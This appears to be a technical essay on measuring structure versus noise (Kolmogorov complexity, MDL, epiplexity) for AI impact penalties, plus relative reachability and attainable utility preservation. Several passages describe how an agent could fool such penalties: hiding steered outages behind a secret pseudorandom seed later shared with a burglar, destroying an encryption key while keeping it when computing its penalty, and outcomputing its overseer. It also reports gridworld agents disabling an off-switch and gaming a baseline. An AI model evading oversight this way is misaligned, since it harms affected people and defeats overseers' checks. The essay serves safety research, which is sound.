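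A program can still search for short two-part codes. It runs all programs of up to a bits and, among the sets they print that contain x, keeps the one with the smallest total of program length and index length. This total can only fall as the search continues, so a discarded model never returns and the choice eventually stops changing, although nobody can tell when. At every stage, the chosen model's deficiency plus K(x) is at most the current total plus a constant. A search that compared estimated deficiencies directly would give no such bound, and it might discard a model and later go back to it.

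### What no proof can establish

Gregory Chaitin proved a related limit in the 1970s. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a program can generate every theorem. If all its theorems are true, there is a number L such that the system never proves K(x) > L for any specific string x, even though the inequality holds for all but finitely many strings. For example, suppose a program searches the system's proofs for one showing that some string has complexity above 20,000, and prints the first such string it finds. If the program, including the axioms, takes 10,000 bits, it can't print a string that complex, so no such proof exists.

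The same limit applies to sophistication. The set {x} is always a model in which x is typical, so the sophistication of x is at most K(x) plus a constant. A proof that x has more than L bits of structure would therefore also prove nearly the same lower bound on K(x). A designer could never prove that a particular state of the world contains a million bits of structure, even if it does. Finding a simple model S of x doesn't prove that x has little structure, because x must also be typical of S. Proving that requires a lower bound on K(x|S), which is subject to the same limit.

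### What happens to a penalty?

Version B, which tests whether an outcome y is typical of the baseline's model S, has the more predictable error. Its penalty is log|S| − K(y|S). If S is fixed and K(y|S) is estimated with a compression program, the estimate is too high, so the penalty is too low, and a better compressor can only raise the penalty.

An agent could exploit the gap between the true and measured penalties by using a pattern that the compressor misses. In the example where 100 of 1,000 households have no power, the index that identifies which 100 takes 464 bits. An agent could choose the households by taking those bits from the binary digits of π. A short program can print these digits, so the true penalty is hundreds of bits, but an ordinary compressor finds no pattern in them, so the measured penalty is about zero.

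Version A compares the baseline's structure S with the outcome's structure T. A common way to estimate K(T|S) is to compress S and T together and subtract the compressed size of S alone. Both compressed sizes are upper bounds, so their difference can overestimate or underestimate K(T|S).

Real compressors show how much this can matter. De Rooij and Vitányi's *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data* lists the compressed sizes, in bits, of a small noisy picture and a garbled passage by Oscar Wilde. The compressors could refer to other text from the same novel when compressing the passage.

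| Compressor | Picture | Passage | Passage minus picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| bzip2 | 3,912 | 3,488 | −424 |
| De Rooij and Vitányi's own | 3,178.6 | 3,234.4 | +55.8 |
| PPMd | 2,896 | 2,744 | −152 |

Each compressor shrinks both objects more than the one above it does, but the difference between their compressed sizes changes sign twice. In the theory, version A's penalty often reduces to the difference between the complexities of S and T. If these two objects were S and T, upgrading the compressor would first cut the penalty from 424 bits to 56 and then raise it to 152. A plan that passed a safety threshold in testing could fail it after an upgrade, or the reverse.

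Unequal search times can also make a program report a difference between two identical states, for example if it searches for an hour for a model of the baseline but only a minute for a model of the outcome. Using the same method and time for both searches avoids this error, but it doesn't help when one state has regularities that the method finds easily and the other has equally simple regularities that it misses.

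### How large are the error terms?

Switching programming languages can change an object's complexity by as much as the length of a translator between them, which for two everyday languages can be many thousands of bits. This hardly matters for the total complexity of a large object, but it can far exceed a structural change of a few bits, such as a doubling of the outages. A designer could choose a language in which that change has a very short description or a very long one.

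Logarithmic terms can be too large to ignore in small examples. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that a large enough drop in the length of the two-part code guarantees a better fit, provided the old model's program was already as short as possible. With the constant from their proof, the drop must be at least 8 log n bits, or about 80 bits for a string of 1,000 bits. In the household example, going from the model "at most 127 ones" to "exactly 100 ones" shortens the code from 548 bits to 474. The second model is better, but the saving of 74 bits is too small for the guarantee to apply.

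Even the point where the curve first meets the line is not sharply defined at this scale, because the curve touches the line at only a limited number of points and can rise above it by a logarithmic amount in between. Which point counts as the first contact depends on how large a constant the designer is willing to ignore.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi call their results "pristine truths that hold in a platonic world" and offer them as a guide for working with more ordinary classes of models.

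### Minimum description length

The minimum description length principle (MDL) also selects the shortest two-part code, but makes the problem computable by fixing in advance a class of models and a code for describing them.

Suppose we have an hourly record of whether one household had power. It covers 1,000 hours, with 20 outages totaling 100 hours. One candidate model treats every hour as the toss of a biased coin. Another is a Markov chain that predicts each hour from the one before, with one probability that an outage starts and another that it continues. A longer chain uses the previous two hours and needs four probabilities.

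Stating each probability takes about ½ log₂ 1000, or 5 bits. A probability estimated from 1,000 observations has a random error of roughly 1/√1000, so stating it more precisely would waste bits.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Biased coin | 5 | 469 | 474 |
| Chain using one previous hour | 10 | 212 | 222 |
| Chain using two previous hours | 20 | about 210 | about 230 |

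The one-hour chain gives the shortest total description because outages tend to continue. If the record has no further pattern, the longer chain shortens the encoded data by only a bit or two but takes 10 more bits to describe. The structure of this record is then the two probabilities of the one-hour chain, and the exact timing of the outages is noise.

In this two-part method, the total depends slightly on how the designer rounds the probabilities. Refined MDL removes that choice by using one code for the whole class. In its best-known form, the length is

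−log P(x | θ(x)) + log Σ P(y | θ(y))

where θ(x) is the setting of the model that fits x best, and the sum runs over every string y of the same length. The first term measures the fit. The second is the price of a flexible class, since a class that can fit almost any string well has a large sum. For the biased coin and 1,000 hours, the sum is about 40, which is roughly the number of different biases that someone could tell apart from 1,000 tosses. Its logarithm is 5.3 bits, so the total is about 474 bits, almost the same as before.

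Once the class is fixed, two designers will calculate the same numbers, and neither has to worry about shorter programs that haven't finished running. However, the models treat every regularity outside the class as noise. These chains assume that all structure in the record lies in the relation between neighbouring hours, so an agent that cut the power at exactly the prime-numbered hours would escape most of the penalty from a measure based on them.

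### Rate-distortion for a single object

Another practical method looks for a simpler object close to the original. A distortion measure d(x, y) gives the error from using y in place of x. For two pictures in black and white, it could be the Hamming distance, which is the number of pixels that differ. Vereshchagin and Vitányi define the rate-distortion function of a single string x as

r_x(e) = min { K(y) : d(x, y) ≤ e }

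This is the complexity of the simplest y within distance e of x. Classical rate-distortion theory instead averages over all the data a random source might produce.

The set of all strings within a distance e of y serves as a model of x. With Hamming distance, these sets are Hamming balls, so the method is the structure function with a restricted class of models. The distortion measure contains the method's assumption about what counts as structure. For a sound file, a sensible measure gives little weight to frequencies that people can't hear.

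The theory suggests a way to remove noise. Suppose x is a clean string with at most a fraction e of its bits flipped at random. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the simplest string within that distance of x is a good candidate for the clean original. With high probability, the set of strings around this candidate is a sufficient statistic of x, so the differences between the candidate and x look like random noise. The candidate need not be the exact original, because another string may be just as simple and close.

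De Rooij and Vitányi tested this on real data, using a compressor in place of K. They wrote their own, which, like the common program bzip2, rearranges data so that similar contexts end up together. It is fast because it calculates the length of the code without writing the code out.

Finding the best y was harder. Searching every possibility worked only for objects that compressed to about 25 bits. A search that made one improvement after another soon got stuck at poor solutions. The researchers instead used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidates and repeatedly varies and selects them. Its practical limit was objects that compressed to about 20,000 bits, which took weeks on a desktop computer.

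One test picture was a cross on a 64 by 64 grid, with 377 of its 4,096 pixels flipped. The candidate with the shortest two-part code took 260 bits and differed from the clean cross in only three pixels. A simple method that flips any pixel when at least five of its eight neighbors have the other color left 40 errors, nearly all along the edges of the cross. That method uses only each pixel's immediate neighbors, so it can't represent a long straight line.

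The same picture also shows how much a compressor can overestimate complexity. Stating which 377 pixels were flipped takes about 1,810 bits, which brings the complete two-part code to roughly 2,080 bits. Compressing the noisy picture directly took 3,179 bits. That estimate was therefore at least 1,000 bits too high, an error several times the size of the structure the search found. Vereshchagin and Vitányi warn that using a real compressor involves "errors that can be high and are in principle unknowable".

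De Rooij and Vitányi had less success with a grey picture of a mouse, 64 by 40 pixels. They added random noise to every pixel and ran the same search, but the candidate with the shortest code was simpler than the one closest to the clean picture. Subtracting it from the clean picture left visible light and dark patches, so it had lost some real structure. They attribute this error to the compressor. Ordinary blurring came closer to the clean picture, although they had tuned the amount of blur by comparing the results with that picture. In an impact measure, losing structure in this way would leave some structural changes unpenalised.

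The compressor also affected which shapes counted as simple. In a search for very short descriptions of the mouse without added noise, its light and dark areas came out as rectangles. This compressor handles rectangles better than circles, although rectangles are not inherently simpler.

The pool of candidates in these experiments never fully settled, so de Rooij and Vitányi had to decide when to stop searching. They waited until at least a night had passed without much improvement and the pool contained something as good as every model they could think of. In the denoising experiments, those models included the clean original, so they used the known answer to decide when to stop, though not to choose among the candidates. This stopping rule would not carry over to an impact measure, because nobody has a noise-free version of the world to compare the candidates with.

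### How many bits are in a neural network?

The structure function can also be read as a limit on prediction. Suppose a predictor goes through x bit by bit and loses −log p bits each time, where p is the probability it gave to the bit that occurs. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the smallest total loss for predictors of complexity at most a is h_x(a), up to logarithmic terms. Language models are trained to reduce this kind of loss, so a network's weights can serve as the model of its training data, with the total loss as the length of the index.

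Standard training minimises only the loss. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) adds the number of bits needed to describe the network, so that memorising accidental patterns doesn't lower the total. Those bits are hard to count. In classical statistics, a model with d parameters fitted to n observations takes about (d/2) log n bits to describe, as in the outage example. But this formula assumes that every setting of the parameters gives different predictions, and in a neural network many settings give the same ones.

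Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extend MDL to such networks with singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. They ask how much of the space of possible weights gives nearly the best predictions. As the permitted extra loss ε shrinks, the volume of that region shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. A large region is cheap to describe, because the weights don't have to be precise. They prove that there is a two-part code that wastes only about

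λ log n

bits compared with a code based on the true distribution, leaving out smaller terms. In an ordinary model λ is d/2, which gives the classical formula. With two parameters and a million observations, that is about 20 bits. If one of the parameters has no effect on the predictions, λ is ½ and the cost falls to about 10 bits.

To test this, they used Pythia, a family of open language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They took copies of each model saved at different points in training and rounded the weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values. They counted a model as more compressible if it could use fewer values before its loss rose by 0.5. They also estimated λ by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much worse the predictions became on average.

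Models with a larger estimated λ needed more values. The relationship was nearly linear over the stretches of training chosen for the fits, with an R² of at least 0.98. Replacing the weight matrices with smaller ones gave a similar but rougher pattern, which levelled off late in training for the largest model. Randomly removing attention heads from the network gave results too irregular to compare with λ.

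This is good evidence that the estimate tracks compressibility as a model trains, but weaker evidence that it measures the right number of bits. Both quantities generally rise during training, so the high R² is less surprising than it looks. Urdshals and colleagues consider the estimates of λ unrealistic because they are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters. The estimates also change with the settings of the sampling method. The theory assumes that observations are independent, which they call a severe weakness for language. The assumption is more reasonable if each long chunk of training text counts as one observation.

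The theory also implies that the amount of structure depends on the amount of data. For a solution with an average loss of ℓ bits per observation, the total code length for n observations is about nℓ + λ log n. Suppose one solution has a loss of 2.00 bits and a λ of 100, while another has a loss of 1.99 bits and a λ of 1,000. The simpler one gives the shorter code up to about 1.9 million observations, and the more complex one does after that. An impact measure that learned its model of the world this way would treat some regularities as noise until its data included enough examples of them. An agent could disrupt something rare but important, such as the workings of a single unusual institution, before the measure counted it as structure.

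Even an exact value of λ would not be enough for version A, because λ measures the size of a model, while the penalty depends on the number of bits needed to turn one model into another. Two networks of the same size may have learned entirely different things. Also, not all the bits in a network's weights are structure, since large language models memorise a good deal of their training text.

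## What changes when the observer has limited computing power?

In a world with simple laws, a program with unlimited time can account for almost everything by replaying history, which leaves very little structure. No real observer can do this. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Marc Finzi and colleagues therefore proposed measuring epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", which is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. People are limited observers too, so an impact measure built on epiplexity might better capture the changes they notice.

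### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Let X be a random source of data, such as a distribution over possible texts, and let T be a limit on running time. The candidate models are programs that can do two things within this limit: draw random samples, and calculate the probability P(x) of any given string x. The best model, P*, minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the model is known. This is the two-part code of MDL with a time limit. Epiplexity is the length of the best model, and time-bounded entropy is the number of bits that remain:

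S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)]

For n fair coin tosses, the best model is a short program that gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is a small constant and the time-bounded entropy is about n. If the source outputs either 010101... or 101010... with equal probability, both quantities are small. The time limit hardly matters in these two cases, but it does matter when the data contain a regularity that takes a long time to use.

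### Pseudorandom data

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that no fast test can reliably tell from coin tosses. Suppose the seed has k bits and the output has n. Let ε be the most by which any fast test's chance of answering "not random" can differ between the generator's output and real coin tosses. For observers limited to fast programs, Finzi and colleagues prove that

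H_T > n − 2 − nε

S_T ≤ c + nε

where c is a constant. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some power of k, and ε shrinks faster than 1 over any power of k, so nε is negligible for long seeds. Nearly all of the output therefore counts as noise. Its Kolmogorov complexity is at most about k, because the seed and the generator reproduce it. A billion bits from a 256-bit seed would have a complexity of a few hundred bits plus the length of the generator, but look like a billion bits of noise to a fast observer without the seed.

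The proof uses any good model as a test for telling the generator's output from coin tosses. Suppose a fast model saves at least t bits on certain strings, meaning that it gives each of them a probability of at least 2^−(n−t). Probabilities add up to 1, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ such strings, and coin tosses produce one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. The generator can't produce them noticeably more often, or the model could be used to tell its output from coin tosses. Adding these bounds over all t shows that the model saves at most about one bit on average. The model that treats all strings alike already achieves a total of n bits plus a constant, and the best model must do at least as well, so its own length is at most about a constant.

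The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, as much of modern cryptography does. Under the same kind of assumption, Finzi and colleagues also prove that the epiplexity of some sources grows without limit as n increases. Their proof uses a family of sources, each with its own secret key. A model can describe one of these sources well by storing its key, but there are too few short programs to describe them all well. At least one source therefore needs a longer program, though the proof doesn't identify which. The guaranteed growth is only proportional to log n, which is about 40 for a trillion bits. Any claim that real data has more epiplexity than this rests on measurement.

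### Two ways to estimate it

Nobody can search through all fast programs, so the estimates come from neural networks. The easier method is prequential coding. A network reads the data one piece at a time, in units called tokens. It first predicts each token, at a cost of −log p bits if it gave that token probability p, and then trains on it. Anyone who receives the encoded tokens can repeat the training and end up with the same network, so the code conveys both the data and the trained model. Subtracting the cost of the same data under the final model leaves an estimate of the model's length:

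Σᵢ (log 1/Pᵢ(zᵢ) − log 1/P_final(zᵢ))

Here zᵢ is the i-th token and Pᵢ is the network just before it trains on that token. This is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. Suppose the loss is 6 bits per token for the first million tokens, 4 bits for the next million and 3 bits for the last eight million. The area above the final level of 3 bits is 3 million plus 1 million, so the model has about 4 million bits of structure. Encoding the data with the trained model takes another 30 million bits, at 3 bits for each of the 10 million tokens. The area is zero for coin tosses, because the loss never falls, and small for a simple repeating pattern, because the loss falls almost at once.

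This estimate is a heuristic because it subtracts one upper bound from another and doesn't provide a program of the estimated length that rebuilds the model within the time limit. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) partly justifies it by proving that the area can serve as an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters. That length is relative to the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce.

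The second method, described in *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), does give a real code. A student network trains on its own samples, which a teacher network chooses. The sender and receiver share a random seed, so both can generate the same list of samples from the student. The sender picks one in a way that follows the teacher's distribution and transmits only its position in the list, which means the receiver doesn't need the teacher. Sending the position takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' predictions.

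For example, suppose the teacher knows that a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the student thinks it is fair. Sending one specific toss to the student takes 1 bit. Letting the teacher choose among the student's samples takes about 0.53 bits, plus a small overhead that becomes negligible when each choice covers a large batch. Once the student has learned the bias, the teacher's choices require almost no bits, while sending specific tosses still takes 0.47 bits each. The total number of bits used for the teacher's choices over all training steps is therefore a better measure of what the student learned.

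Finzi and colleagues found that the area method usually gives a value several times larger than the teacher–student code, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order. The teacher–student code took two to ten times as long to compute. Both methods count a regularity as noise if neural networks don't learn it.

### What the experiments found

One experiment used elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from the current states of that cell and its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so specifying one takes 8 bits. The networks received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

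| Rule | Behaviour | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Low | High |
| 54 | Complex, with moving patterns | High | Medium |

For an observer with unlimited time, rules 15, 30 and 54 all have the same tiny amount of structure, because a program can apply any of them 48 times. The networks learned rule 15 almost immediately, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 as training went on. This is roughly the distinction Aaronson and colleagues wanted for the coffee cup, and it didn't require anyone to choose a smoothing function.

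The order of the data also affected the results. In a second experiment, networks with 1 million to 160 million parameters were trained on 5 billion tokens of chess games. The moves came before the final board for some networks and after it for others. Working out the board from the moves is straightforward, but predicting the moves from the board requires a better understanding of the game. With enough computing power, the board-first data had both higher epiplexity and higher time-bounded entropy.

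With a time limit, the earlier guarantee that the choice of encoding makes little difference holds only if a fast program can undo the change of encoding. Two designers of impact measures who record the same world in different formats could therefore find different amounts of structure in it.

A third experiment compared text, chess games and small pictures, again with 5 billion tokens of each. Text had the most epiplexity and pictures the least, although the pictures contained the most total information. More than 99% of the information in the pictures was noise, such as the exact brightness of individual pixels. Qiu and colleagues also found far more learnable structure in text than in images.

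Finzi and colleagues extended the comparison to larger datasets with published formulas for how a network's loss falls as it grows and sees more data. If computing power is not the bottleneck, their estimate for D tokens is

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

where β and D₀ are constants fitted to each kind of data. For language, β is 0.285 and D₀ is 1.49 billion. A trillion tokens of text then have about 90 billion bits of structure and 2.7 trillion bits of noise. With the constants for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, a trillion tokens have only about 5 billion bits of structure. These figures use the area method, so they are probably several times too high, but they are vastly larger than the few hundred bits that the laws of physics and the age of the universe would take.

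### Does more structure mean more useful structure?

After training on chess games, the networks learned two new tasks from 50,000 examples each. The board-first networks did about as well as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a network learns more that it can reuse from data with more epiplexity, but they stress that this doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task.

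Later work gives the idea some support. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained separate networks on five kinds of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on other tasks, though five points are very few. They also used estimated epiplexity to choose training data for networks with 1.3 billion parameters, which averaged 43.3% accuracy, compared with 42.8% for the best earlier method and 42.2% without selection. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) studies programs that generate training data and found that higher epiplexity went with better predictions of real text, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.64. Epiplexity was less reliable for comparing similar programs. In two of three searches for better programs, an earlier program had higher epiplexity than the final one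 but gave worse results.

Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built a case in which total structure didn't reliably predict usefulness. Dataset A had an elaborate, regular background and only a rare, weak version of the signal needed for the task. Dataset B had a simpler background and a frequent, clear signal. A score based on how well a network predicted the data was higher for A than for B in all three runs. But on the task, with an altered background, B was ahead by 25 and 47 percentage points in two runs and behind by less than one point in the third. Li's score is only a stand-in for epiplexity and the data are artificial, so the result doesn't refute the correlations, but it shows why an impact measure can't assume that the largest structures are the most important.

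Optimising an estimate can also make it unreliable. Su and colleagues trained a text generator to produce data from which another network would learn as much as possible. Their reward measured that network's progress on all the data generated so far. When they instead rewarded progress on the current batch alone, the generator drifted towards text close to noise. An agent that minimises a penalty also optimises against whatever estimate the designers use, so a similar problem could arise.

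### The encrypted archive

Suppose an agent encrypts a 10-billion-bit archive with a 256-bit key, then destroys the key and every unencrypted copy. Before encryption, say, the best fast model of the archive took 100 million bits and left 4 billion bits of noise.

For an observer with unlimited computing time, encrypting the data changes hardly anything. A program that contains the key and the cipher can encrypt or decrypt the data, so the Kolmogorov complexities of the original and encrypted data differ by at most a few thousand bits. Encryption with a fixed key is also one-to-one, so it shifts the structure function by at most the same amount. Version A, which counts the bits needed to convert one structure into the other, would normally give a penalty of at most a few thousand bits for making 10 billion bits unreadable.

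A time limit gives a very different result, because an encrypted archive can then be indistinguishable from coin tosses. Many ciphers combine each bit of the text with a bit from a pseudorandom generator. If a fast test could distinguish the encrypted archive from coin tosses, it could also distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out.

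| | Readable archive | Encrypted archive, key destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | At most about 4.1 billion bits | Within a few thousand bits of the same value |
| Epiplexity | 100 million bits | Almost 0 |
| Time-bounded entropy | 4 billion bits | About 10 billion bits |

An observer with limited computing time can't distinguish the encrypted archive from noise. This matches the human loss, since nobody can read the archive any more. If version A used only fast models and fast programs, it would need about 100 million bits to recover the old model, and would set the penalty accordingly. Version B, which tests whether an outcome is typical of the baseline, could detect the encryption even without a time limit if its model described readable text. But in a world with simple laws, its model would be those laws, and an encrypted archive is a typical product of them.

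The loss of structure shown in the table depends on treating the key as unknown. Epiplexity limits how long a program runs, but not how long it takes to find the program. For any one key, there is a fast program with that key written into it that decrypts the archive and applies the old model. This program is longer than the old model by only 256 bits plus the length of the cipher. The epiplexity drops to almost nothing only if X covers the encrypted archives for all possible keys, because no short program can contain every key. A network trained on the encrypted archive would show the loss in either case, since training would not find the key.

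An agent that still has the key when it calculates its penalty could therefore conclude that it has destroyed nothing. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar point about simulated markets, where the epiplexity of the data can fall sharply once the observer has the simulator's code. To prevent the agent from reaching that conclusion, the designers would have to make it treat the key as random even though it chose the key itself.

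Another difficulty is that structure falls by much less than 100 million bits if the measure covers the whole world and not just the archive. Much of the 100-million-bit model would describe the documents' language, and describing other texts in that language still requires that part of the model. Time-bounded entropy would still rise by 6 billion bits, and a penalty could count that rise instead. But such a penalty would also punish an agent for harmlessly filling a blank disk with coin tosses.

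### A new place to hide

The time limit also makes some steering harder to detect. If an agent used the digits of π to choose which households lose power, an ordinary compressor would not find the pattern, but a better one could. If the agent instead used a pseudorandom generator with a secret 256-bit seed, no fast program without the seed could find the pattern, so a time-limited version B would give a penalty of about zero.

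Anyone with the seed could still work out which houses would be dark. If the agent did this every night, it would need to give a burglar the seed only once. So the computing limit that lets the measure detect the loss of the archive also prevents it from detecting this plan.

### One world or many samples?

Epiplexity describes a random source or a large dataset, whereas the minimal sufficient statistic describes a single string. Finzi and colleagues show that the obvious way to define a time-limited version for a single string fails, because it assigns every string the same small amount of structure. This version takes Koppel's definition of sophistication, which uses programs that halt on every input, and compares the length of the two-part code with that of the shortest fast program for the string. A small program can take any other program as input, run it for a fixed time, and output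 0 if it hasn't finished. This program always halts, and given the shortest fast program for a string, it produces that string. It can therefore serve as the model of every string.

Koppel's definition doesn't become trivial because, without a time limit, no program that always halts can run every other program in this way. With a time limit, a designer has to supply a distribution or many comparable samples. The agent's predictions could provide the distribution. If the designer instead splits the world into samples, such as separate documents or daily sensor records, they have to choose how many to use. By the formula for language, doubling the text increases its structure by about 64%, so two measurements of an unchanged world would differ if one used more samples than the other.

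### Whose time limit?

The line between structure and noise also depends on whose computing power sets T. Suppose the archive's key had only 60 bits. A computer that tests a billion keys per second would need up to 37 years to try them all, but a data centre with a million such computers would need about 20 minutes. If T is the agent's limit and the agent controls the data centre, the archive still counts as readable, even though its owners have lost access to it.

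An ordinary person's computing limit seems closer to what matters to people, but it is too strict if it excludes their computers. Nobody can read a disk by eye, so under that limit encrypting a disk would destroy no structure. People also depend on software they could never analyse themselves, and the measure might treat changes to that software as noise. The limit of the overseer, meaning the people and machines that check the agent, is the most practical choice because the overseer has to compute the penalty. A more powerful agent could still make changes that only look random to the overseer.

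A larger T doesn't always reveal more structure. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues trained some networks to predict the row after 64 steps directly and others to work out the stages in between as well. With little computing power, direct prediction gave the shorter description, and its epiplexity rose at first as the networks learned more about the moving patterns. Above a certain level of computing power, the step-by-step networks gave the shorter description, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule, and epiplexity dropped abruptly. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) also reports that epiplexity rose and then fell as the observing network got larger, in data that language models generated for their own training.

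Finzi and colleagues expect more computing power to reveal more structure in natural data at any realistic budget. Designers would therefore have to use the same compute limit T for the baseline and the outcome, even if the overseer's computers improved in between. But the agent's own computing power might keep growing, which could let it disguise a wider range of changes as noise.

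## How have tested impact measures dealt with irrelevant detail?

The best-known impact measures tested on agents, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, compare what the agent can do, not states of the world. This avoids some of the problem with irrelevant detail, because a harmless change usually doesn't affect what the agent can do. But the agent still needs a description of the world to work out what it can do, and irrelevant detail in that description can affect the measure.

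### Counting the states that remain within reach

Earlier methods for safe learning checked whether the agent could return to a given state, such as its starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that a penalty of this kind reaches its maximum after any irreversible act, so an agent that breaks a hundred vases is penalized no more than one that breaks a single vase. Their measure, relative reachability, takes into account how many states the agent has put out of reach.

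Let R(x; y) be γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from state x to state y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If there is no route, R(x; y) is zero. The penalty for being in state s instead of the baseline state b is

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where the sum runs over all states y and |S| is the number of states. This is the average loss of reachability.

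Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need not include anything the designer really wants. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of type i that the agent could collect, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a now. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

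Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

and the agent's reward is its task reward minus λ times this amount. AUP counts gains as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a measure that counted only losses would miss this.

In a tiny example gridworld, a room contains a vase, a clean wall and a chair that can stand on either of two squares. In one step the agent can move the chair, break the vase or leave a permanent mark on the wall. There are eight states, ignoring the agent's own position. The agent can reach all of them at first, but breaking the vase rules out the four in which it is intact. Moving the chair only puts four states one step further away.

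Suppose AUP uses three auxiliary goals: an intact vase, the chair on the left square and the chair on the right square. Each goal gives one point per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If the chair starts on the left and the agent does nothing for one step, the agent could still collect discounted totals of 100, 100 and 99 points on the three goals, respectively. Breaking the vase reduces the vase total to zero, for a penalty of 100/299. Moving the chair to the right lowers one chair total by a point and raises the other by a point, for a penalty of 2/299.

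| Action | Relative reachability | AUP with these three goals |
|---|---|---|
| Move the chair | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Break the vase | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Mark the wall | 0.50 | 0 |

Both measures distinguish the broken vase from the harmless rearrangement. But relative reachability gives a mark on the wall the same weight as a broken vase, because it counts every lost state equally. AUP ignores the mark only because none of the three goals involves the wall.

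Suppose the state also records ten specks of dust, which the agent disturbs whenever it crosses the room and can't put back. A careful crossing leaves one state in 1,024 within reach, and a crossing that breaks the vase leaves one in 2,048. Without discounting, relative reachability gives penalties of 0.9990 and 0.9995, which are nearly equal because the measure has saturated, as the sum of distances between particles did for the weather. AUP with the three goals gives the same penalties as before. However, if the designer had instead given every complete state its own random reward, the goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of dust.

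### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP using goals that assign a random reward to every state. They used five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid, such as pushing a crate irretrievably into a corner. AUP got the best outcome in all five, and in the crate world as few as five random goals were enough. They suggest that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes along with the ability to achieve others, so preserving the ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals tends to preserve the ability to achieve the right one too.

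Relative reachability failed in two of the five tests. In one, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a fall, and the agent gets a reward for lifting it off. The baseline was the world in which the agent had never acted, where the vase breaks. The agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which returned the world to the baseline. In the other, the agent disabled its off-switch because the measure counted only losses. AUP avoids the first problem by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. Krakovna and colleagues adopted this baseline in a later version of their paper, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses it.

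Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The results are therefore evidence about baselines, and provide little evidence about whether measures based on goals are better than measures based on states. They provide even less evidence about how the measures handle irrelevant detail, because the test worlds have only dozens of states and almost everything in them matters.

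Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that exact relative reachability is unworkable beyond gridworlds, since it requires computing the reachability of every state from every other. They suggest using a sample of representative states and giving more weight to the states that people value, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. Both changes would help with irrelevant detail such as dust, but they require somebody to decide which states are representative or valuable.

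### Is the state of the world the wrong thing to compare?

Turner made a broader case against comparing states in a 2019 blog post, *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*. Turner argues that people who try to define impact start by asking which things are impactful, then slip into the easier question of how different two states of the world are. Turner thinks it is better to start by asking why something seems like a big deal to us. Losing your keys or being locked in a room barely changes the physical world, but either can ruin your plans. Some physical difference is necessary for an event to matter, but many large differences don't matter. On Turner's account, an event has a big impact on someone if it changes how well they can get what they want.

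A commenter on the post gives the example of a pile of money. If it is fifty steps away, it makes little difference whether it is in front of you or behind you. If it is on the Moon, moving it to Alpha Centauri makes no difference either, despite the enormous distance. In both cases the states belong together because the same things are possible in them. This coarse-graining is based on what an agent can do and wants to do, whereas the minimal sufficient statistic groups states by how compactly a program can describe them.

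This suggests an answer to the objection from chaos. In a chaotic world every action is irreversible, including doing nothing, because the air never returns to exactly the same arrangement. An agent therefore cannot preserve access to exact states, but it can preserve its ability to achieve auxiliary goals. If one of those goals is to have a vase in the room, breaking the vase makes that goal harder to achieve, whatever the air molecules are doing.

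Whether a measure ignores irrelevant detail depends on the goals it uses. If they are random functions of the complete state, irrelevant factors such as the positions of air molecules dominate them. One option is to define the goals over what the agent can perceive. An agent that can't see air molecules can't distinguish two states that differ only in where those molecules are. But it may not be able to see a poisonous gas either, so limited perception can also hide things that matter.

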